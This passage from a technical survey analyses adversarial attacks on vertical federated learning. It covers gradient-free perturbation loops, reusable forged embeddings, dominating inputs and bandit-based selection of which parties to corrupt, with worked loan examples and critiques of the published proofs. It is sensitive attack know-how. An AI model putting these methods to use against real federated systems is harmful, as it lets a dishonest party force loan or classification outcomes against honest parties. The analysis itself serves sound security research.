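Yet Ilyas and colleagues got good results with estimates that were very inaccurate by this measure. They attacked an ImageNet classifier on 1,000 images, each with a randomly chosen target class, using a smoothing width of 0.001 and 50 queries per estimate. The formula gives an error of about 100 times the length of the gradient. The attack succeeded on 99.2% of the images, with a median of 11,550 queries, far fewer than a single full finite-difference gradient would need.

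This probably works because an attacker doesn't need an accurate gradient. The contribution $\delta(\delta\cdot g)$ can point far away from $g$ but never against it, because its dot product with $g$ is $(\delta\cdot g)^2$, which is never negative. A small enough step against the estimate therefore lowers the loss, or at worst leaves it unchanged, as long as the loss is nearly linear. Most of the error lies in directions that hardly affect the loss. The attacker also stops as soon as the predicted label changes, whereas Berahas and colleagues study methods meant to approach a minimum. Chen and colleagues similarly argue that their own estimates can be rough, because one well-known white-box attack uses only the sign of each gradient entry.

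Ilyas and colleagues also keep only the signs. Each step moves every pixel value by 0.01 on a scale from 0 to 1, and they limit each value's total change from the original to 0.05. Taking signs makes the step size independent of how steep the loss is. However, a small step is no longer guaranteed to lower the loss, because a tiny, badly estimated entry counts as much as a large one.

Yao and colleagues use NES for vertical federated learning because queries are limited and NES needs fewer of them than finite differences. This reason is stronger when embeddings are long. In their experiment on film reviews, each party sends 512 numbers, so estimating one gradient by finite differences for two corrupted parties would take 2,048 queries, more than the 2,000 the attacker has for the whole sample. NES lets the attacker take many rough steps within that limit. With 16 numbers, 2,000 queries would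 be enough for about 60 nearly exact gradients, and finite differences look at least as good as NES.

### Random search

An attacker can also build a perturbation without estimating a gradient. *Square Attack* (Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues, 2019) uses random search, an optimisation technique from 1963. The attacker makes a random change to the current perturbation, submits one query, and keeps the change only if the loss is lower than the best so far. Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues observed that successful perturbations usually move every value up or down by the full permitted amount, so their attack mainly searches perturbations of this kind, switching square patches of pixels between the two limits. In the loan example there are only four such perturbations, and the best is the (0.5, −0.4) found above. The keep-if-better rule would work on any embedding, but the square patches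 would be harder to carry over, because they suit networks that process neighbouring pixels together, and neighbouring numbers in an embedding may be unrelated.

### The loop for one sample

Yao and colleagues' algorithm processes the samples in a batch one at a time. For each sample, the attacker starts with a perturbation of zero and proceeds as follows.

1. It clips the perturbation, which means that it cuts any entry outside the budget back to the limit.
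2. It submits the altered embedding and checks the predicted label. If the attack has succeeded, it stores the perturbation and goes on to the next sample.
3. Otherwise it draws $n/2$ random directions and adds their negatives, which gives $n$ test perturbations around the current one. It clips these as well.
4. It submits the $n$ test embeddings, computes the loss from each returned probability vector, and forms the NES estimate.
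5. It moves the perturbation against the estimate, by a distance that depends on a learning rate, and returns to step 1.

The update and the next clipping together are

$$\eta \leftarrow \mathrm{clip}\big(\eta - lr\cdot\hat g,\; -\beta(ub-lb),\; \beta(ub-lb)\big),$$

where $lr$ is the learning rate. Unlike Ilyas and colleagues, Yao and colleagues use the sizes of the entries as well as their signs.

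The version of the loan example below runs the loop with symmetric differences instead of random directions, so that the numbers are reproducible. It uses a learning rate of 0.1 and a limit of 0.3 per number.

| Check | Perturbation | Probability of "approve" | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | (0, 0) | 0.332 | reject |
| Second | (0.100, −0.134) | 0.430 | reject |
| Third | (0.186, −0.248) | 0.518 | approve |

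The attacker succeeds after two updates and 11 queries, made up of three checks and two sets of four test queries. It stops well within its budget because the loop ends once any perturbation changes the label, rather than continuing until it finds the strongest one. But the result is so close to 0.5 that a slight change in the bank's embedding before the final decision could cause the applicant to be rejected again.

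Yao and colleagues allow at most $Q/n$ updates, rounded down, where $Q$ is the query budget per sample. This limit doesn't count the query used for the check at the start of each round. With 2,000 queries per sample and an $n$ of 50, the value from Ilyas and colleagues, 40 full rounds would take 2,040 queries. An implementation that must stay within the budget should divide $Q$ by $n+1$ instead.

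Clipping the test embeddings in step 3 keeps every query within the budget, so the same limits hold whether a detector checks only the final embedding or all of them. Clipping also distorts the slope estimate slightly. When a number in the embedding has reached its limit, the test query that would push it further leaves it in place, and only the opposite query moves it. The difference between the two losses then reflects half the intended distance, so the estimated slope for that number is about half its true size. The estimate keeps its sign, so the attacker still moves in the right direction, but more slowly if the number needs to come back from the limit.

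In Yao and colleagues' algorithm, the attacker accepts every update, even one that raises the loss. In the general scheme that Fu and colleagues give for score-based attacks, the attacker keeps a new candidate only if its loss is lower than the current one's. Yao and colleagues' attacker already makes a query at the start of each round, so it could compute the loss from the answer and undo a harmful step without extra queries. However, accepting an occasional bad step can help it escape a point where every small change raises the loss.

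### What the budget permits

The budget $\beta(ub-lb)$ depends on the range of the numbers that the attacker controls. In the loan example they run from −0.1 to 0.2, a range of 0.3. The permitted change of 0.3 therefore corresponds to $\beta = 1$, the maximum. Yao and colleagues use $\beta = 0.3$ by default. At that value each number could move by 0.09, which would raise the probability to 0.405, and the applicant would still be rejected. Increasing both numbers by one unit would raise the logit by 3.5, so the attacker needs to raise each number by a little more than 0.2 to get the loan approved, which requires a $\beta$ just above two thirds.

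Longer embeddings make small values of $\beta$ more dangerous, because many small changes add up. If the attacker had 16 numbers with the same average weight as the two in the example, a change of 0.09 in each would shift the logit by 2.52 instead of 0.315. A model with more inputs would probably learn smaller weights, so the real shift should be smaller. In Yao and colleagues' targeted attack on FashionMNIST, a dataset of small clothing images, the success rate generally rose with $\beta$ up to 0.3 and hardly changed after that.

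Tying the limit to the range helps because the limit then adapts to the scale of the embedding. If a bottom model produced numbers ten times as large, the permitted changes would also be ten times as large. But the limit is the same for every number in the embedding, and a single outlier can inflate it. Adding a third number, 5, to the financial company's embedding increases the range from 0.3 to 5.1. At $\beta = 0.3$, each number may then move by up to 1.53, including the two that were close to zero. A detector that checks only overall magnitude might accept this, but one that checks each number against its usual range could easily flag it. The range also covers all corrupted parties together, so adding a party with more widely spread numbers loosens the limit for the others.

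### Embeddings and raw features

The attackers described by Yao and colleagues and by Qiu and colleagues change embeddings, while Pang and colleagues use finite differences on one party's raw features. A dishonest party can change either its embeddings or its raw features, but the two tasks differ in the range of valid values and in other ways.

Embeddings are better suited to small test steps than raw features are. The financial company can change an embedding value from 0.2 to 0.21, but it cannot report that a customer holds 3.01 accounts without revealing the manipulation. Embeddings can also be much shorter than the records behind them. In Yao and colleagues' experiment on Real-Sim, a text-classification dataset, 10 parties share 20,958 features, so each has roughly 2,100. Estimating the slopes for one party's features one by one would take about 4,200 queries, compared with 32 for an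 embedding of 16 numbers.

A party that wants to change its features can still take advantage of the shorter embedding. It knows its own bottom model $f_a$, so it only has to estimate the part of the gradient that lies beyond it. By the chain rule,

$$\nabla_{x_a} L = J^{\top}\, \nabla_{h_a} L,$$

where $x_a$ stands for its features and $J$ contains the slope of each embedding number with respect to each feature. The party can compute $J$ exactly, without any queries, if its bottom model is differentiable. Multiplying it by the estimated embedding gradient gives the gradient for all the features.

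Altering the embedding directly gives the attacker more freedom than altering the features, but the result may be less plausible. Altered features still pass through the real bottom model, so they produce an embedding that the model can output, whereas a directly altered embedding may not correspond to any possible record. In several of Yao and colleagues' experiments, including those on credit data and clothing pictures, the bottom model ends with a ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero, so an honest party never sends a negative number. The budget, however, allows the attacker to lower a zero to $-\beta(ub-lb)$, and a server that knows the design of the bottom models could reject the embedding because it contains a negative number. The attacker can avoid this by also clipping at zero, but it can then only raise the numbers that are at zero, not lower them.

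## Preparing one contribution in advance and reusing it

The loop for a single sample may need hundreds of answers about the same applicant, and a lender that allows only one application will not provide them. Qiu et al. and Pang et al. therefore have the attacker query in advance, using other people's records, to find a false contribution that works for many samples. The attacker then submits it once for the target applicant. This is difficult because the contribution must work alongside honest embeddings that the attacker has never tested it with.

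### One embedding for each pair of classes

In the generation attack, the attacker prepares a separate embedding for each pair of a source class, which the model currently assigns, and a target class, which the attacker wants. A single embedding that turns every sample into the target class would be most convenient, but Qiu and colleagues consider it hard to find without true gradients and with control of only some features. When the chosen applicant comes up, the prepared embedding $v$ completely replaces the attacker's honest one, so the attacker's own record of that person no longer matters.

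The attacker measures its progress with the margin loss, the gap between the highest probability among the other classes and the target class's probability. It builds $v$ as follows.

1. It collects a small set of samples that the model assigns to the source class with high confidence.
2. It sets every number in $v$ to zero, because a random starting point might already resemble some class.
3. It picks one sample from the set and one position $i$ in the embedding, both at random.
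4. It submits two queries for that sample, one with the number at position $i$ raised by 0.01 and one with it lowered by 0.01, and computes the slope from the two losses.
5. It subtracts the slope from that number and returns to step 3 until it has used up its query budget.

The default is 300 rounds, or 600 queries for one pair of classes. With embeddings of 16 numbers, each number gets about 19 updates. The sample changes each round, so the attacker in effect lowers the average loss over the whole set.

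Choosing confident samples makes sense, since an embedding that flips a firm rejection will probably flip a borderline one too. But it makes the slopes hard to measure, because the margin loss is nearly flat when one class has almost all the probability. Qiu and colleagues therefore scale very small slopes up to the order of 0.1, but this doesn't help if rounding has already made the two losses equal.

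The loan example shows why a reusable embedding has to be stronger than one made for a single person. The logit for "approve" was 1.5 times the financial company's first number, minus 2 times its second, plus 2 times the bank's number. Take three applicants for whom the bank sends −0.6, −0.9 and −1.5:

| Bank's number | Logit if the company sends (0.5, −0.4) | Logit if it sends (1, −0.8) |
|---|---|---|
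| −0.6 | 0.35 | 1.90 |
| −0.9 | −0.25 | 1.30 |
| −1.5 | −1.45 | 0.10 |

The model approves an applicant when the logit is positive. The first embedding is enough for the original applicant but not for the other two. The second works for all three because it is twice as large. Qiu and colleagues' algorithm sets no perturbation budget, so the attacker can make the embedding even larger.

The attacker also has to know which prepared embedding to use. With two classes this is easy, because an attacker who wants an approval needs only the embedding that turns "reject" into "approve". With ten classes there are 90 ordered pairs of current and desired class, and preparing an embedding for each would take 54,000 queries at the default setting. The attacker would then have to guess the target person's current class without querying the model about them, presumably from the features the attacker holds.

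Each slope also requires two different answers about the same person. A lender would therefore block this form of the attack by applying the one-application rule to everybody, including the people in the attacker's practice set.

### How success depends on feature share and class pair

Qiu and colleagues mostly tested the attack with two parties. They divided tables by column, texts by words and images by a vertical cut. For each dataset, they fixed one source class and one target class, and averaged the attack success rate over ten prepared embeddings.

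The attack worked best on data about company bankruptcies, advertising clicks and film reviews, where the attack success rate (ASR) was near 99% once the attacker held more than 30% of the features. On MNIST (handwritten digits) and CIFAR-10 (small photographs in ten classes), the ASR became considerable only when the attacker held more than 50%. On facial expressions, it reached 99% only when the attacker held 90%.

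Qiu and colleagues suspect that the difference between tables and images comes from how the features are divided. In a table, each party has complete attributes, but splitting a photograph may leave neither party with a complete object. For facial expressions, they point to the model, which classified only about 60% of test images correctly even without an attack.

The number of classes could also explain much of this pattern. The three easy tasks all have two classes, and the image tasks have more. Qiu and colleagues also tested CIFAR-100, which has similar images to CIFAR-10 but 100 classes instead of 10. They split the images the same way, and the attack did worse than on CIFAR-10 when the attacker held less than 70% of the features.

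Zhao and colleagues reran the attack on datasets whose features come from naturally separate sources, using the same training set-up for every attack they compared. They list the results under one name, without separating the versions with and without interference in training. Each rate is an average over target classes.

| Dataset | Classes | ASR | Expected with no effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| NUS-WIDE | 2 | 96.30% | 50% |
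| Vehicle | 3 | 89.56% | 33.3% |
| Satellite | 4 | 38.93% | 25% |
| PTB-XL | 5 | 28.75% | 20% |
| KUHAR | 18 | 7.82% | 5.6% |
| CIFAR-10 (artificial split) | 10 | 64.12% | 10% |

The last column assumes that samples already in the target class count as successes. If every class is the target once, a contribution that changes nothing then scores one divided by the number of classes. This assumption seems right, because another attack in the same comparison scored exactly this baseline on Vehicle (33.33%) and KUHAR (5.56%). Compared with the baseline, the attack is strong on the two datasets with the fewest classes and close to useless on KUHAR. The number of parties also varies, from two to 16, so the decline may not be due only to the number of classes. CIFAR-10 doesn't fit the trend, and it is the only dataset here that researchers split artificially.

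Even within one dataset, success depends heavily on the pair of classes. Qiu and colleagues tested all 90 ordered pairs in CIFAR-10 with a 30% feature share. These are some of the results in both directions:

| First class | Second class | ASR, first to second | ASR, second to first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Horse | Deer | 87.23% | 50.81% |
| Ship | Automobile | 79.00% | 40.85% |
| Airplane | Automobile | 56.74% | 12.03% |
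| Horse | Automobile | 0.01% | 8.34% |

The average success rate over all 90 pairs is about 21%. Only 13 pairs exceed 50%, and each of these consists of two animals or two vehicles. Qiu and colleagues attribute this to similarity between the classes. That makes sense, but similarity is clearly not enough by itself, since turning a frog into a horse, both animals, succeeded in only 0.08% of cases. Their other CIFAR-10 experiments used airplane to automobile, whose success rate is more than twice the average. Their CIFAR-10 results by feature share are therefore probably optimistic for an attacker who cannot choose a pair with a high success rate.

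Many attempts that miss the target class still change the prediction. An embedding prepared to make the model classify dogs as cats may make it predict "deer" for some dogs instead. Qiu and colleagues conclude that an untargeted attack would be easier.

An attacker can do better by also interfering with training. It adds the same random noise vector to its embeddings of a few training samples from the target class, so that the top model learns to associate the noise with that class. It later starts its search from the noise instead of from zero. With 50 such images in CIFAR-10 and a 50% feature share, the attack success rate rose from nearly 60% to over 90%. However, the attacker needs to know some labels and loses the advantage of behaving honestly throughout training. In another variant, an attacker who sees no output uses a surrogate model instead of queries.

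Qiu and colleagues also tested a much simpler method of reuse, the replay attack. The attacker searches ordinary predictions for a person whom the model assigns to the target class with high confidence, for example above 0.9, and saves its own embedding of that person. It later sends this embedding in place of the target applicant's. The attacker needs to see probabilities, but it doesn't have to submit any false embeddings before the attack itself, and the one it then sends comes from a real record. The replay attack is weaker than the generation attack. On CIFAR-10 with a 50% feature share and honest training, its attack success rate was 30%, about half as high. However, it is more realistic for a party that receives outputs but can't request extra predictions.

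### Inputs that fix the prediction whatever the others send

Pang and colleagues remove the restriction to one source class. They look for adversarial dominating inputs, which are features that one party can submit to fix the joint output almost regardless of what the others contribute. Let $f(x_a, x_b)$ be the model's score for the target label, where $x_a$ stands for the attacker's features and $x_b$ for those of the other parties. An input $x_a^*$ is dominating if

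$$\mathrm{Var}_{x_b \sim D_b}\big[f(x_a^*, x_b)\big] \le \epsilon,$$

where $D_b$ is the distribution of the honest parties' data and $\epsilon$ is a small number. In other words, the score hardly changes when the attacker keeps its own input fixed and the honest records vary.

Suppose that in the loan example the bank's number always lies between −2 and 2, so it adds between −4 and 4 to the logit. If the financial company sends (2, −2), which adds 7, the logit is always between 3 and 11, and the probability of approval is always between 0.953 and almost 1. The variance of this probability cannot exceed 0.0006. The bank still computes and sends its number every time, but no value in its range can lead to a rejection.

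Pang and colleagues prove that such inputs exist in two common designs. In vertical logistic regression, the output is

$$f(x_a, x_b) = g\big(\theta_a^\top x_a + \theta_b^\top x_b\big),$$

where $g$ is the logistic function and $\theta_a$ and $\theta_b$ are the model's weights. If the attacker makes $\theta_a^\top x_a$ more and more negative, the output approaches zero for every honest record, and so does its variance. The proof for neural networks is similar. It covers a top model with a single layer followed by a ReLU, and it treats the embeddings as the inputs.

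The proof assumes that a mixture of normal distributions can approximate the honest parties' data, that the attacker's input has no limits, and that the model gives this input some weight. The first assumption isn't really necessary. If scores between 0 and 1 all approach zero, their variance vanishes whatever the distribution, and in the ReLU case the honest contributions only need a finite variance. The proof does depend on the input having no limits. Pang and colleagues also give a proof for bounded inputs, but it requires the bounds to satisfy a further condition, so it doesn't guarantee that every system has a dominating input.

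The result also doesn't guarantee that an attacker can obtain any label it wants. In logistic regression the attacker can do this, because pushing the logit the other way takes the output to one. With the ReLU, the proof only shows that the attacker can hold a score at zero. If the attacker pushes the score up instead, the score keeps growing and still varies with the honest records. The model might then predict the target label every time even though the variance is not small.

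In their experiments, Pang and colleagues use a test that looks directly at the label. They pair $x_a^*$ with each of the $n$ records in the honest party's test data and count how often the model predicts the target label $y_v$:

$$r(x_a^*) = \frac{1}{n} \sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathbb{1}\big(\hat{y}(x_a^*, x_b^i) = y_v\big) \ge 0.95.$$

A stricter version of the test requires 99%. On Credit, a dataset of 30,000 bank customers, 25% of ordinary inputs pass the 95% test without any manipulation. Five out of six customers belong to the same class, which probably makes one constant answer easy to obtain. Pang and colleagues regard these inputs as false positives and suggest checking separately whether the honest party's contribution is negligible.

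A dominating input resembles a universal adversarial perturbation, a single change that makes a classifier mislabel many different images. Pang and colleagues compared the two on MNIST, with each party holding half of every image. Their universal perturbations caused misclassification in about 90% of cases, which is usually considered effective. Yet when the attacker applied them to its halves, none of the resulting inputs passed the 95% test for dominating inputs, and only 0.21% would have passed at 90%. Their method designed to create dominating inputs succeeded on 33.9% of the attacker's inputs.

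Universal perturbations and dominating inputs have different aims, so the comparison doesn't show that universal perturbations are weak. Most universal perturbations are meant to produce any wrong label on many complete images, while a dominating input must produce one particular label as the other half of the image varies. The comparison does show that an attacker can't expect a universal perturbation from research on ordinary classifiers to override the other parties.

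### What the attacker needs to know about the victim's records

In Pang and colleagues' attack, the attacker makes a dominating input by starting with one of its real inputs and adjusting it against a small set of the victim's records, one record at a time. Each adjustment lowers a weighted sum of the loss for the target label and a saliency score, which measures how strongly the output responds to small changes in the victim's features. The bounded version also penalizes large changes and limits each feature's total change to that feature's variance in the attacker's own data.

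With white-box access, the attacker could compute the saliency score exactly, but in the black-box version it estimates the score with finite differences, comparing the outputs for a victim's record $x_b$ and a slightly altered record $x_b + \delta$. This comparison requires someone to change the victim's data, so the attacker can't make it using only the loss values it gets by changing its own contribution.

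Pang and colleagues propose that the attacker recruit customers it shares with the bank. These customers tell the attacker what is in their bank records, then give the bank a slightly altered version, perhaps by opening a second account. The experiments use 20 victim-side samples drawn at random from the test data. *HASSLE* (2025), a study of a related attack, likewise assumes that shared customers may collude for money.

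The plan is plausible for information that customers report themselves, such as income, but it is harder to see how they could alter a repayment history that the bank recorded. Pang and colleagues acknowledge that a bank might discover the scheme by examining its customers' data closely. The plan also requires the bank to score the accomplices repeatedly, unless a single pass through the set happens to be enough.

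The method needs few records because the changes that work against different victims are similar. Pang and colleagues collected the changes calculated for many MNIST records and extracted the directions they had most in common. Changes rebuilt from five of these directions still controlled the prediction for over 80% of the victim's inputs, and changes rebuilt from ten did so for close to 90%.

The table gives the share of the attacker's inputs that passed the 95% test. The black-box columns show results after the attacker adjusted its inputs. The random inputs were drawn uniformly from the attacker's feature space.

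| Dataset | Ordinary inputs | Random inputs | Black-box, bounded | Black-box, bounded, no known records | Black-box, unbounded |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NUS-WIDE | 0% | 0% | 40.0% | 14.9% | 45.2% |
| Credit | 25.0% | 52.7% | 54.1% | 54.0% | 99.0% |
| Vehicle | 0.86% | 10.5% | 87.1% | 57.2% | 96.4% |
| MNIST | 0.87% | 0% | 33.9% | 15.5% | 78.8% |
| CIFAR-10 | 2.63% | 0% | 91.3% | 69.3% | 97.7% |

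On four of the five datasets, the attack does much better than random inputs. On Credit, the bounded version hardly improves on them, so its 54.1% is a poor measure of the method's quality. The unbounded version succeeds there, but it may produce features that no real customer could have. Under the stricter 99% test, the bounded result falls to 4.85% on MNIST and 43.8% on CIFAR-10.

In the version without known records, the attacker knows only the range of each of the victim's features and makes up 20 records within those ranges. The attacker then doesn't need to learn real customers' data, but still needs predictions for the made-up records, which it can't submit from its own side. Pang and colleagues say that the method fails if the attacker knows nothing about the victim's data. Huang and colleagues also reuse one prepared change for all samples, but prepare it on a surrogate model and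 need no loss values from the real one.

These success rates count how many of the attacker's inputs can be made to override at least 95% of the victim's, whereas ASR counts how many attacked samples get the desired label. Pang and colleagues also report an average that is closer to ASR. On MNIST, a bounded black-box input produced the target label with 85.82% of the victim's records on average, although only a third of these inputs met the 95% threshold. On CIFAR-10 the average was 98.15%, much higher than the nearly 60% that Qiu and colleagues reached with the same 50% feature share and honest training. The two experiments aren't directly comparable, because Pang and colleagues' attacker could use victim-side records and alter 10,752 numbers per sample, while Qiu and colleagues' attacker had 16 numbers.

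Pang and colleagues also estimated how much an attacker would earn by using dominating inputs in a federation that pays parties for their influence. They based the estimate on the saliency of each party's features, since the software they tested doesn't calculate rewards. On MNIST, the attacker's estimated share of the payment rose from 43% with normal inputs to 83% with dominating ones.

A party with enough features can dominate with ordinary inputs. When Pang and colleagues gave one party 19 of the 28 columns of each MNIST image, 72.4% of its ordinary inputs passed the 95% test, but none passed when it had eight columns. They recommend dividing features fairly evenly, but in a real federation the division depends on what data each party has.

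The effect of adding parties depends on whose features the new parties take. Pang and colleagues divided MNIST images among two, three and five parties, so the attacker's share shrank each time. Even with white-box access, the success rate of the bounded attack fell from 34.5% to 9.4% and then 3.2%. Qiu and colleagues instead kept the attacker's share of the features at 10% and gave each new party another 10%, taken from the party with the labels. Their attack succeeded more often as the number of parties grew, although the attacker's part of the top model's input shrank from half with two parties to a tenth with ten. They suggest that an attacker with few features has more influence when no single honest party holds most of the remaining features.

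## Choosing which parties to corrupt

The outsider in Yao and colleagues' attack can alter at most $C$ of the $M$ connections at a time but doesn't know which parties influence the top model most. Yao and colleagues therefore divide the attack into two problems. The inner problem is to find a perturbation for each sample, given a set of connections, which the attacker does with the NES loop described earlier. The outer problem is to choose that set.

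### One arm for each set of connections

In each round of the attack, the attacker chooses a corruption pattern, runs the loop on a batch of new samples, and records the ASR for the batch. It then chooses a pattern for the next round.

Choosing which parties to corrupt is a multi-armed bandit problem, named after a gambler choosing among slot machines. Each machine, or arm, pays a random reward with an unknown average, and the gambler learns about an arm only by playing it. In the attack, each possible set of $C$ connections is an arm, and the batch's ASR is the reward. The reward for the same set varies between batches because the samples differ and the loop uses random directions.

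The number of arms is

$$N = \binom{M}{C} = \frac{M!}{C!\,(M-C)!}.$$

An attacker who can alter two of seven connections has 21 arms. With three of 28 it has 3,276.

Bandit researchers measure a strategy's cost by its regret, which is the reward it loses by not playing the best arm every time. If $\mu_k$ is the average reward of arm $k$, $\mu_1$ that of the best arm, $\Delta_k = \mu_1 - \mu_k$ the gap between them, and $n_k(T)$ the number of times the attacker plays arm $k$ in $T$ rounds, the expected regret is

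$$\mathbb{E}[R(T)] = \sum_{k=1}^{N} \Delta_k\, \mathbb{E}[n_k(T)].$$

For example, if the best pair of connections has an average ASR of 40% and the attacker spends 50 rounds on a pair with 30%, its regret is 5, which means 640 fewer successes with 128 samples per batch. Regret suits an attacker who wants as many successes as possible over a long period. An attacker who wants one particular loan approved would care only about finding a good set before that application arrives.

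### Thompson sampling

The attacker has to try unfamiliar sets of parties to learn how well they work, but trying weak sets reduces its number of successful attacks. Thompson sampling balances trying unfamiliar sets with reusing those that have worked well. W. R. Thompson proposed the method in 1933 for assigning patients to treatments in medical trials. It remained obscure until studies around 2010 found that it often matched or beat better-known methods (Qu, Namkoong and Zeevi, 2025, *A Broader View of Thompson Sampling*).

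In Yao and colleagues' version, the attacker draws a random guess for each arm in every round,

$$\theta_k \sim \mathcal{N}\!\left(\hat\mu_k,\; \frac{1}{n_k+1}\right),$$

and plays the arm with the highest guess. Here $\hat\mu_k$ is the arm's average reward so far and the second entry is the variance. After one trial the guesses for an arm have a standard deviation of 0.71, so even an arm with a poor first result will sometimes get the highest guess. After 99 trials the standard deviation is 0.1, and the attacker rarely returns to an arm whose average is far below the best.

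*Analysis of Thompson Sampling for the multi-armed bandit problem* (Agrawal and Goyal, 2011) was the first paper to prove that the method's expected regret grows only with the logarithm of the number of rounds. Going from 750 rounds to 7,500 raises $\ln T$ from 6.6 to 8.9, so most of the learning happens early. But each arm adds its own logarithmic term, so Yao and colleagues write the bound for plain Thompson sampling as $N\,O(\log T)$, which becomes large when there are thousands of sets.

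### Dropping weak sets early

Yao and colleagues' variant, Thompson sampling with empirical maximum reward (E-TS), restricts the search to a shortlist of promising arms. It works as follows.

1. During a warm-up of $t_0$ rounds, the attacker uses plain Thompson sampling on all arms.
2. In each later round $t$, it looks at the arms it has tried at least $(t-1)/N$ times, which is the average number of trials per arm. The highest average reward among them is the benchmark.
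3. It shortlists every arm whose record of best rewards is at least as high as the benchmark.
4. It uses Thompson sampling on the shortlist, plays the chosen arm and updates that arm's figures.

The record in step 3 is an average of running maxima. After each trial of an arm, the attacker notes the highest reward that the arm has given so far, and it averages these notes:

$$\hat\varphi_k = \frac{1}{n_k}\sum_{j=1}^{n_k} \max(r_{k,1}, \ldots, r_{k,j}),$$

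where $r_{k,j}$ is the reward from the $j$-th trial of arm $k$. Suppose the attacker has tried three pairs of connections three times each:

| Pair | ASR in each trial | Average | Running maxima | Record |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.38, 0.42, 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.38, 0.42, 0.42 | 0.407 |
| B | 0.34, 0.45, 0.32 | 0.37 | 0.34, 0.45, 0.45 | 0.413 |
| C | 0.20, 0.24, 0.19 | 0.21 | 0.20, 0.24, 0.24 | 0.227 |

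The benchmark is A's average of 0.40. B stays on the shortlist because its record is high enough that it might turn out better than A, while C drops out. The record depends on the order of the results, which is odd for a measure of an arm's potential. If B's 0.45 had come last, its record would have been 0.377, below the benchmark, and the attacker would have dropped it.

An arm off the shortlist gets no trials, so its record cannot improve. It can return only if the benchmark falls, for instance because the leading arm has a run of bad batches.

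### What the regret bound promises

Yao and colleagues call an arm competitive if its expected running maximum, averaged over all $T$ rounds, is at least as high as the best arm's average reward. With $D$ competitive arms, their bound on the expected regret of E-TS is

$$\mathbb{E}[R(T)] \le D\,O(\log T) + (N-D)\,O(1).$$

The regret from each competitive arm grows logarithmically, while the regret from each of the other arms stops growing. If only 10 of 3,276 sets were competitive, the attacker would soon stop losing successes by trying the other 3,266.

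The idea closely resembles one in *Multi-Armed Bandits with Correlated Arms* (Gupta, Chaudhari and colleagues, 2019), but that method relies on information that Yao and colleagues' attacker doesn't have. In Gupta and colleagues' example, an advertiser chooses between versions of an advert. Someone who likes one tennis-themed version will probably like another, and the advertiser knows in advance an upper limit on how well one version can do given the response to another. The advertiser can therefore use results from a well-tested version to rule out one it has hardly shown. Without such limits, the method becomes an ordinary bandit algorithm, and every inferior arm again adds regret that grows logarithmically with the number of rounds.

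E-TS builds each arm's record only from that arm's own rewards. Gupta and colleagues deliberately judge arms using only data from well-tested arms, and warn that relying on small samples could eliminate the best arm. E-TS uses well-tested arms to set the benchmark, but it can drop an arm after two trials.

An unlucky warm-up can make the attacker permanently drop the better set of connections. Suppose one set always has an ASR of 0.5, while a second has 0.4 or 0.8 with equal probability and so averages 0.6. If the attacker tries each set twice during a warm-up of four rounds, the second set has a one in four chance of giving 0.4 both times. Its record is then below the benchmark of 0.5, so the attacker drops it. The first set always gives 0.5, so the benchmark never changes and the attacker never returns to the second set, losing an average of 0.1 per round. The expected regret therefore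 grows in proportion to $T$, which is much faster than $\log T$. With a warm-up of fixed length, the bound would need some further condition to exclude cases like this.

This agrees with Herbert Robbins's 1952 observation, cited by Qu and colleagues, that a procedure for maximising long-run average reward must keep returning to every arm, or it may miss the best one. *Further Optimal Regret Bounds for Thompson Sampling* (Agrawal and Goyal, 2012) also describes a lower bound by Lai and Robbins in which every inferior arm contributes regret that grows with $\log T$. A method that avoids this growth usually needs extra knowledge about the arms.

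The proof has a gap. Yao and colleagues assume that the attacker tries every arm at least twice during the warm-up, and then use an upper limit $\delta$ on the probability of not playing the best arm in a given round. Their next inequality requires $\delta$ to be at most $(N-1)/N$, which is below 1. But their formula for $\delta$ gives more than $2(N-1)$ for any gap between arms up to 1, the largest possible. With 21 arms, $\delta$ is above 40. The later steps depend on this inequality, so the proof doesn't establish the bound.

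Even if the bound were correct, it would say little about an attack of realistic length. The $O(1)$ terms are constant only in the number of rounds. For each non-competitive arm, the limit on the expected number of trials includes

$$\frac{4N}{\Delta_k^2},$$

and for each competitive but inferior arm it includes

$$\frac{8N(N-1)}{\Delta_{\min}^2},$$

where $\Delta_{\min}$ is the smallest gap. With 21 arms and gaps of 0.1, these come to 8,400 and 336,000 trials. With 3,276 arms, they are about 1.3 million and 8.6 billion. Yao and colleagues' main experiment on FashionMNIST lasted 750 rounds, and no arm can have more trials than there are rounds.

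The number of competitive arms can also increase with time. If every sample has some chance of being misclassified whichever connections the attacker alters, any set of connections will eventually have a batch in which the attack succeeds on every sample. This raises the set's running maximum to 1, so every arm eventually becomes competitive. The bound for E-TS then has the same form as the one for plain Thompson sampling.

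### Results on six datasets

The evidence for E-TS is therefore experimental. Yao and colleagues tested it on six datasets with 10 trials each. By default the attacker altered two connections and could make up to 2,000 queries per sample. The parties held equal parts of the data, except in Caltech-7, a set of object photographs where each party had a different kind of image feature.

| Dataset | Parties | Possible pairs | Warm-up rounds | Warm-up rounds per pair |
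|---|---|---|---|---|
| Credit | 7 | 21 | 50 | 2.4 |
| Real-Sim | 10 | 45 | 50 | 1.1 |
| FashionMNIST | 7 | 21 | 80 | 3.8 |
| CIFAR-10 | 8 | 28 | 80 | 2.9 |
| Caltech-7 | 6 | 15 | 80 | 5.3 |
| IMDB film reviews | 6 | 15 | 40 | 2.7 |

The number of parties for Credit is uncertain, because Yao and colleagues also give it as six. On Real-Sim, 50 rounds were too few to try all 45 pairs twice, so this experiment didn't meet the assumption in the proof. The other experiments had enough rounds, but Thompson sampling doesn't distribute them evenly.

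E-TS reached an ASR between 38% and 99% in targeted attacks and between 41% and 99% in untargeted ones. The range reflects differences in both the data and the perturbation budget $\beta$, which varied from 0.05 for film reviews to 0.3 for Credit, Real-Sim and Caltech-7.

Yao and colleagues compared E-TS with four alternatives. The benchmark was an attacker who altered the best pair of connections from the start. An attacker who kept to one randomly chosen pair had a clearly lower ASR, and one who chose a new random pair each round had a steady but mediocre ASR. Plain Thompson sampling and E-TS both approached the ASR of the best pair, and E-TS got there faster. The choice of connections therefore matters a great deal, and an attacker can learn which ones to alter from the ASR alone.

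In the targeted attack on FashionMNIST, the best pair to corrupt was parties 1 and 7. Each party held a strip of the image four pixels wide, so these two held the outer strips if Yao and colleagues numbered the strips in order. An attacker guessing without data might well have chosen the middle. E-TS first settled on an inferior pair but recovered, choosing parties 1 and 7 consistently after 140 rounds, while plain Thompson sampling was still switching between pairs.

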